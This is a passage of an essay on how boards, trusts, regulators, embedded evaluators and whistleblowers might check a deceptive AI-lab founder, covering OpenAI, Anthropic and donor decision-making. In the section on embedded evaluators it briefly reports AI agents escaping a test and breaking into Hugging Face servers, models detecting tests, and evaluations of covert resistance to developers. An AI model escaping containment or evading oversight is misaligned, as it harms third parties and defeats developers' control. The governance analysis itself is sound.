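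WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This only partly contradicts Toner, because in both accounts the board no longer believed its chief executive. They differ over whether he deserved it. The full report might show who was right, but as with the Mintz inquiry into Effective Ventures, outsiders have only the client's summary. None of the evidence shows that Altman misled the public about OpenAI's purpose, which is what a deceptive founder would do.

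The directors had the votes but had not prepared for what would follow. They had no explanation that the staff could accept, no agreement with Microsoft and no successor who was certain to stay. A board that may have to dismiss a founder needs to arrange these things in advance without relying on the founder's office, which is difficult for directors who have no staff of their own.

### The 2025 restructuring and its conditions

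Investors disliked the board's power to dismiss the chief executive for the good of humanity. In 2024 OpenAI planned to buy the charity out, leaving it with a minority stake and a very large sum to give away. Chan Loui estimated the charity's likely share at around $40 billion, enough to make it one of the biggest foundations in the world. But she doubted that any sum could make up for losing control, because the charity existed to guide the technology from inside the company.

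After protests from former employees, community groups and others, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers confirmed in a letter to California's attorney general, which Lovely obtained, that the charity could dismiss the directors of a new public benefit corporation. But those directors would have to balance the mission against the shareholders' interests, whereas the old agreement put the mission first. Tyler Whitmer, of the campaign group Not for Private Gain, objected that the plan also moved enforcement from public officials to "self interested shareholders". The finance chief of SoftBank, which had recently invested $30 billion, said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed".

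In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed a revised version of OpenAI's restructuring plan to go ahead on conditions. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance.

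The safety rule addresses much of the criticism from May, but it leaves commercial decisions to the ordinary balancing duty, and somebody has to decide which decisions are about safety. A greater weakness was that the two boards were nearly the same. When the deal closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who were not on the company's board, which helps but still leaves most directors on both.

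Whether this board could overrule Altman depends on who sits on it as much as on its formal powers. The former employee who spoke to Lovely said that the 2025 board had "a supermajority of Sam loyalists", while OpenAI's lawyers told the attorney general that the board was stronger than ever. Neither source is neutral. If the employee was right, the foundation's power to dismiss directors would do little to constrain Altman. The conditions of the agreement with the attorneys general could also change. An expert told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify it, should the structure make it hard for the company to sell shares to the public.

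### What Musk and Open Philanthropy got for their money

Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars before losing a struggle for its leadership in 2018. He later sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose he had paid for. OpenAI replied that he wanted to harm a competitor to xAI, the AI company he had since started. Both claims could be true. In May 2026 a jury rejected the lawsuit, in which Musk had sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

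Musk's charges of betrayal therefore remain allegations. The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was candid with his directors in 2023, or whether the restructuring was good for the public. Juries can reject a donor's claim for many reasons, including that the donor waited too long or that nobody had made a binding promise. But the verdict suggests that other donors shouldn't count on a court to hold a founder to the original purpose, since few could spend as much on lawyers as Musk could.

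Open Philanthropy had tried to secure its influence in advance, but it also ended up with little. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic. Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the same year, and some observers suppose that she effectively took over his seat. If so, the grant supplied one of the four votes against Altman, and the board could not have removed him without it. Critics of the grant point out that Altman returned within a week anyway, and that OpenAI had meanwhile gained respectability from a well-known safety funder. Defenders reply that for several days forecasters thought Altman might stay out for good, and that narrowly losing in 2023 does not make the 2017 decision foolish.

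The defenders are right that the outcome alone doesn't show the grant was a mistake. But a funder that pays for a board seat needs a way to keep it when its representative leaves, and a single seat gives it little power anyway. A funder might do better to ask for a written veto over changes of purpose, or for grant payments that stop if the board loses its power to dismiss the chief executive.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

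Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and later made a different arrangement, in which a separate trust chooses most of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic as its outside lawyers, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who would gain this power over time. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. According to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trustees now choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

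Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested". Their only share carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors.

The trust held this majority in practice only briefly before the filing. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates it to 14 April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. In May another of the trust's directors resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October, so three of the six directors came from the trust. The others were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director chosen by investors. Under the company's rules, Dario Amodei as chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict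 of interest. He would certainly have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would not have removed him anyway. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the seven co-founders gained a special share of their own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many other shares the company issues. It lets them elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, though Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

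| Decision | Who has the power at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Choosing and removing four directors | The trust |
| Electing the other three | Shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board, by majority |
| Changing the public purpose | The board proposes, shareholders vote |
| Choosing trustees | The existing trustees |
| Daily management and strategy | The executives, under the board |

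So the trust could have Dario Amodei dismissed, but not easily. If the three directors whom the founders elect all supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. If each had a 0.6 chance of doing so, the chance that all four would is 13 per cent, the same as for OpenAI's board in 2023. The trustees have an advantage over that board because they could replace any of their four directors who refused to act, so the 13 per cent applies only to a first attempt.

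The founders' power also has limits. Dario and Daniela Amodei are only two of the seven, and if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes. A founder who quits, sells too many shares or loses their position for cause can lose their place in the group, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. These rules protect better against one founder turning malicious than against seven friends gradually persuading one another, and the seven have worked closely together for years.

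### What the trust can't do, and who can change it

The filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wants them to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether its leaders have reason to test future models carefully rather than rush them to market. The company must tell them in advance about certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. For most other information they depend on the directors and the company, and the board calculation shows how much that can matter.

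The trust also has fewer AI specialists than one might expect. In late October 2026 four of its five seats were filled: by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This may matter less than it seems, because experienced outsiders with reputations of their own have little need of the founders' approval and are well able to spot a chief executive who misleads them. But without expert advice from outside Anthropic, they would find it harder to tell whether a technical assurance about a new model was true.

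Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that independent directors make up the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, which gives a founder early warning and a chance to object, but the published accounts don't mention a veto.

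A founder who could abolish the trust would have little to fear from it, so the rules for changing it matter as much as its powers. Outsiders have had trouble finding those rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority required. In October 2026, loops searched the company's charter, found no such override, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was secret. The trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October, four days before the public filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

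Shareholders should have some power to override the trustees, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody and a bad group could otherwise control the company's board forever. Morley and his colleagues called the shareholders' power a failsafe for this reason. An academic paper that Fortune described in June 2026 judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's even though a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Whether such a power exists matters much less than whether the founder can reach the required supermajority with help from people who depend on the founder.

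Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would be worrying. Anthropic has created a class of employee shares that carries votes on a few matters but no right to profits. If he is right, Anthropic's rules give its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally to save Altman's job in 2023. Employees might use it to protect the mission from bad trustees, but they might also side with a popular founder whom the trustees had good reason to remove, especially if their own shares would lose value when that founder left.

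## Regulators, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

If the directors won't overrule a founder, somebody outside the organisation may still be able to. Officials can demand records and go to court, evaluators can test a company's models, and employees can tell either group what is happening inside the organisation.

| Outside check | What it can see | What it can compel | Who pays | How a founder could weaken it |
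|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | Annual returns, and all the books in an examination | Taxes on insiders who take too much; loss of tax exemption | Taxpayers | Stay small and keep insider deals plausible |
| State attorney general | Registrations, and whatever a subpoena reaches | Repayment, removal of directors or closure, through a court | Taxpayers | Write a broad purpose, or don't be a charity |
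| State AI laws | Safety plans and reported incidents | Fines and, in Illinois from 2028, audits | Taxpayers, and probably developers for the audits | Stay below the thresholds or write a vague plan |
| Evaluator inside a laboratory | What the company agrees to show | Nothing | Mostly the evaluator's donors, with free computing from the company | Narrow the scope, remove evidence or end the agreement |
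| Employees | Daily conduct | Nothing directly | The employee, who may lose the job | Tell few people, or make speaking expensive |

### How rarely anyone examines a charity

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, can demand a charity's books and withdraw its tax exemption. It can also tax an insider who took more from the charity than their work was worth, at 25 per cent of the excess and then at 200 per cent if the insider doesn't repay it. A founder who skims donations has good reason to fear an examination, but few charities undergo one. *Tax-Exempt Organizations* (US Government Accountability Office, 2014) found that the IRS examined 0.71 per cent of charities' returns in 2013, a lower rate than for individuals or companies. At that rate, a charity has a 93 per cent chance of going ten years without an examination (0.9929 to the tenth power), and the rate has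 since fallen.

The IRS is more likely to audit a crooked charity than an average one, because it picks out returns that look odd and follows up complaints. But the founder can also read the form and work out which answers would look odd.

Starting a charity is also easy. Since 2014 the smallest charities have been able to apply for tax exemption on a short form. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, checked a sample of the organisations approved this way and found that 37 per cent had founding documents that failed a basic legal test. A charity that normally takes in $50,000 a year or less can then file an electronic postcard instead of accounts, so donors may have no record of spending to check when the founder is new and they need it most.

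State attorneys general have stronger powers, since they can ask a court to remove directors or close the charity, but they have very few staff. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott et al., 2016) counted about 355 full-time posts nationwide, for more than a million charities. Delaware and California set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, but a research group with ten staff can't expect the same attention.

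Both kinds of regulator mainly look for misused money, so neither would have a case against a founder who spent every dollar on the charity's stated purpose, even if the founder meant to keep control of the result.

### Three state laws for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about AI itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety plan, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

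New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act also covers developers with revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

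One clause of SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which comes close to outlawing the "Dr Evil" founder. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a self-deceived founder would often be safe. To catch a deliberate liar, the state would need somebody to tell it the truth. The company also writes the safety plan it must follow, and a founder can make the plan so vague that it is hard to break. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year.

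Nearly every AI-safety charity falls far below these thresholds because it earns too little and trains no large models. The thresholds therefore exempt MIRI, evaluators such as METR and campaign groups such as the Center for AI Safety. This is sensible because these groups have no dangerous model to report on.

The revenue test leaves a more worrying gap, because a well-funded laboratory could train an enormous model and still have less than $500 million in revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised about $3 billion before it had anything to sell. In California, a laboratory below the revenue threshold would keep some duties, such as reporting incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety plan. There is no sign that Safe Superintelligence is hiding anything. But a founder who wanted a powerful AI for private use would have no reason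 to sell it, and so might never reach the threshold.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. The company may already have used the model internally for months, the model may detect that it is being tested, and much of the danger depends on how the company monitors it. Apollo cited an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, which occurred much earlier in development than the final tests. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Early access also matters for the "Dr Evil" hypothesis, because a founder who meant to use an AI against others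 would not need to release it.

In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) gives the details in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any right to block publication. It can remove information only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio and Accenture, which also evaluate Anthropic, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

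Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" too. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run and expects to test the company's monitoring systems again. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

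| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models covertly resist their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Freely only with pre-approved staff | No general employee-like access |
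| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the limits in detail. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a release. The committee's directors would therefore see findings that the public can't, but they would have to be willing to use them against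 Altman.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

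Even with perfect access, these projects wouldn't test the founder. Apollo is checking whether models work against their developers' intentions, so a model that faithfully obeyed a malicious developer would pass. METR has a wider remit at Anthropic that includes safety practices and incidents. This gives it a better chance of noticing if an executive gave a model secret orders, though it would have to be looking for that.

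Redactions have already made one assessment hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of about twice the earlier rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The work began in August, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help rival developers.

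METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to take the conclusion largely on trust. The finding alarmed people who fear self-improving AI, but it was hardly bad news for a company about to sell shares, so its publication is only weak evidence that Anthropic would allow the publication of a finding that damaged it.

### Who checks the evaluators

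Most evaluators are themselves AI-safety organisations, so any question a donor might ask about Anthropic's founders also applies to their founders. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, a benefit Gyges values in the millions of dollars.

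The ties extend to METR's funding. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) helped fund. Open Philanthropy's former head, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving's main funders hold shares in Anthropic, and that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Anthropic can also end METR's work there at any time.

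Gyges also accuses Dario Amodei of bad faith for comparing METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The facts in the essay don't establish bad faith, because someone whose colleagues all know one another may honestly fail to see why an outsider objects.

METR's record is the best answer to the charge that it is too friendly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and publicly found the argument inadequately supported. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Its defenders can add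 that few people outside the laboratories have the skill to do this work, and most of those few have friends inside.

These examples show that METR will publish criticism, but not what it would do with a finding that could ruin the company. Companies that choose their own inspectors tend to get lenient ones. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues described an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

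METR takes no fee, so it avoids the most obvious part of that problem. But Anthropic chose it and can end the arrangement. Illinois's audits will have the same problem if developers pick their own auditors. Making the auditor a public official wouldn't fully solve it either. David Beim, a Columbia professor who reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in 2009, found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

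For a donor or official, an evaluator's ties to a company matter much more when it reports no problem than when it reports one. Suppose a founder has a 2 per cent chance of hiding something serious. If an independent evaluator would find and publish it 60 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to 0.8 per cent. If an evaluator with close friends at the company would do so only 20 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers it only to 1.6 per cent. Criticism from a friendly evaluator deserves at least as much weight as criticism from a stranger. Gyges suggests that METR should pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would cost little and help readers judge which kind of evaluator it is.

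### What employees expose, and what it costs them

Insiders expose far more fraud than auditors do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report found that tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds its members investigated, and more than half of those tips came from employees. External audits uncovered 3 per cent. Many of the cases involved junior staff stealing from their employer, and employees may find it much easier to report a junior colleague than the founder.

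*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) is closer to the founder's case. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82 per cent said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. In health care, where the law often pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Nobody offers a similar reward for exposing a founder who is dangerous but hasn't stolen anything.

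Both sets of figures count only frauds that somebody exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The estimate is based on companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, since their new auditors had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely.

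In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, far more than most founders ever give up to show they are sincere.

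Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to do so. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but as chief executive he was responsible for it either way. Within days OpenAI withdrew the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said that summer that it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

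The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 is harder to judge. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company didn't disclose what the information was or who received it.

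In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak, one of the three, said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. A letter from the three said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI possible to monitor, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

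Both accounts could be partly true. People doing honest safety work can break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against employees it finds inconvenient. To settle the question, an investigator would need to see the messages and find out how OpenAI had treated similar breaches in other departments. Whoever is right, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will be more hesitant to speak to an evaluator. The list of pre-approved staff that OpenAI introduced six weeks later tells employees what they may safely do, but it also lets the company choose whom the evaluators hear from.

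Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This doesn't protect an employee who reports the danger only to an independent evaluator such as METR. It also doesn't protect the staff of a small charity, because the rule covers only developers of the largest models.

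A founder can also reduce the risk of a tip by telling fewer people. If *n* people know a secret and each has a chance *q* of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 50 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting wrongdoing, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2 per cent, the total falls to 64 per cent. With three people and no intimidation, it is 14 per cent. A secret is therefore easier to keep at a small charity than at a large laboratory, even if the charity's staff haven't signed confidentiality agreements. A report also achieves little unless the person who receives it is willing to act, as the managers who left Alameda found in 2018.

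## Deciding whether to fund, join or raise an alarm

No combination of boards, audits and evaluators brings the chance of deception down to zero, so a donor has to decide how much of it to accept. Let *p* be the probability that the founder is deceptive, *B* the good that a grant would do under a sincere founder, and *H* the harm it would do under a deceptive one. On average the grant does more good than harm if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which is the same as:

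*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, the limit is 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. The invented founder who had refused a good job but reportedly misled the board came out at 3.9 per cent, so he or she narrowly passes. Safeguards that halve the harm without reducing the benefit raise the limit to 9.1 per cent.

| Harm compared with benefit | Highest acceptable probability of deception | The same, if safeguards halve the harm |
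|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The top row suits a small research charity, where a deceptive founder could do little harm beyond wasting the money. The bottom row might suit a leading developer. An unknown founder with a 2 per cent chance of being deceptive would fail at the 1,000-times level, even with nothing suspicious on record, unless safeguards removed about 95 per cent of the harm.

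All these inputs are guesses, and modest changes to them reverse the answer. If the refused job is almost worthless as evidence, the probability that the founder is malicious is 9.3 per cent, which is above the limit even with the safeguards. If the harm is 30 times the benefit, the limit drops to 3.2 per cent and the founder is again above it.

Averages can also mislead a donor. Suppose the organisation is equally likely to stay small or to become a leading developer. If it stays small, the founder has a 1.8 per cent chance of being deceptive, and a deceptive founder could do 5 times as much harm as an honest one would do good. If it grows, the chance is 6 per cent and the harm is 35 times the good, because deceivers who want power push harder for growth. The averages are still 3.9 per cent and 20 times, but the expected harm is now 1.10*B* against an expected benefit of 0.96*B*, so the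 donor should refuse.

A grant that passes the test may still not be the best use of the money. Funding a founder with a 3.9 per cent chance of being malicious yields an average gain of only 0.18*B*, so a charity that would reliably deliver 0.5*B* is the better choice. *B* can also be negative. Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute's central plan was dangerous even in well-meaning hands. If he was right, even complete confidence in Yudkowsky's intentions would not have justified funding it.

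### Choices between yes and no

Safeguards that halve the harm raise the average gain from 0.18*B* to 0.57*B*. They would still be well worth having even if legal fees and delay used up a tenth of the benefit.

The cheapest check is to telephone people who used to work for the founder and promise them confidentiality. Suppose 40 per cent of deceptive founders and 5 per cent of sincere ones have a former colleague who would give a serious, specific warning. A warning then raises 3.9 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to 2.5. Either result takes the donor well clear of the 4.8 per cent limit. (If the warning comes from whoever reported that the founder misled the board, the donor has already counted it.)

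The donor should find some of the references independently. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Pace (2023) describes vetting two visitors to an office he ran for people working on AI risk and related causes. The references one of them listed were positive or strongly positive, and the serious complaints came from other people.

Paying in instalments lets a funder keep some bargaining power. *Withholding Payments and Terminating Grants*, part of a handbook for grantmakers, warns that a funder loses "a lot of clout" after making a grant, and advises agreeing at the start which budget problems, late reports or missed targets would stop the next payment. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms & Conditions* make payments depend on compliance and on results that the foundation approves. A grantee needs written permission to change any budget category by more than 10 per cent.

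Paying a grant in instalments works well against a founder who is idle or diverting money, but badly against one who keeps every promise until the organisation no longer needs the donor. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy. By the time OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Open Philanthropy had no payments left to withhold under that grant, and Karnofsky was no longer on the board.

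A board seat gives a donor information that no annual report would contain. But a director's legal duty is to the charity rather than the donor, and directors often come to like the founder. An independent audit is worth paying for if someone other than the founder chooses the auditor and the contract covers dealings with the founder's other companies.

Conditions for stopping should name events that an outsider can observe, such as the board losing its power to dismiss the chief executive or an auditor resigning. "If we lose confidence in the leadership" is too vague, because a donor who has praised a founder in public for five years will be slow to admit having lost confidence.

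### Whether funders enforce their conditions

There is little evidence on how often funders act on such terms. A reporter for The Scientist's *Wanted* tried to trace grants that the US National Institutes of Health had revoked, and found that the agency's records did not mark them consistently, so it was nearly impossible to tell whether a particular grant had ended as planned.

The law requires some funders to act on suspected misuse. When an American private foundation gives to a body that isn't a public charity, such as a company, it generally needs the grantee to sign a commitment to repay misused money, report every year and make its records available, according to the IRS's *Terms of grants*. If the foundation learns that money may have been misused, it must try to recover it and must withhold further payments until the grantee has taken extraordinary precautions. Otherwise the foundation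 may owe tax on the grant, according to the IRS's *Violations of expenditure responsibility requirements*. Individual donors have no such duty.

Getting money back is harder than withholding it. Exponent Philanthropy's *Can a foundation recoup grant funds from a grantee?* advises having a signed agreement specifying what happens if the grantee misuses the funds. But an agreement doesn't help if the grantee closes with no assets, because there is then "just no money to get back", as the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Good Grants Gone Bad* puts it.

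Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-known attempt by a donor to enforce an AI organisation's purpose. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust he could enforce. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor can't stop a nonprofit from converting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that a judge still sent the claims to trial.

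A jury found that Elon Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, so neither ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Other donors would be safer putting the purpose of their gift in a contract and seeing a lawyer within months of a suspected breach.

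### How the choice differs for applicants and directors

A donor can spread money over twenty organisations, but a job applicant has to pick one and may give it years. However, an employee sees the founder's daily conduct, and an honest colleague makes a secret harder to keep. This helps only if the employee can afford to leave. Applicants should therefore find out before signing what they would forfeit by criticising the organisation later, and should not count on whistleblower laws, which cover few of the people in this field. Writing about one organisation, Pace also gives advice that is sound anywhere, which is to have a legal employment contract, a salary paid into the employee's own bank account, and personal copies of every financial agreement.

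Some popular warning signs fit too many people to be useful. One commenter on Pace's post told readers to run from anyone who regularly talks about "saving the world". Another searched the forum where the post appeared and found more than 10,000 hits for the phrase.

Directors have the right to see records and question staff, and they remain responsible until they resign. If a director resigns, the charity may lose the only person who was asking questions. Directors who applied the funding formula literally would dismiss any founder with more than a 4.8 per cent chance of being deceptive. At that threshold, they would dismiss twenty sincere founders for every deceptive one. It would be better to require a second signature on large payments, or a second person's approval for access to a powerful model. These checks may remove much of the danger with little inconvenience to a sincere founder.

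An inquiry sacrifices even less of the organisation's benefit. Suppose it uses up 2 per cent of that benefit and has an even chance of exposing a deceptive founder in time to prevent the harm. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, the inquiry is worthwhile whenever the probability of deception exceeds 0.2 per cent. Directors should therefore investigate even when the evidence is far too weak to justify a dismissal.

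### What suspicion costs

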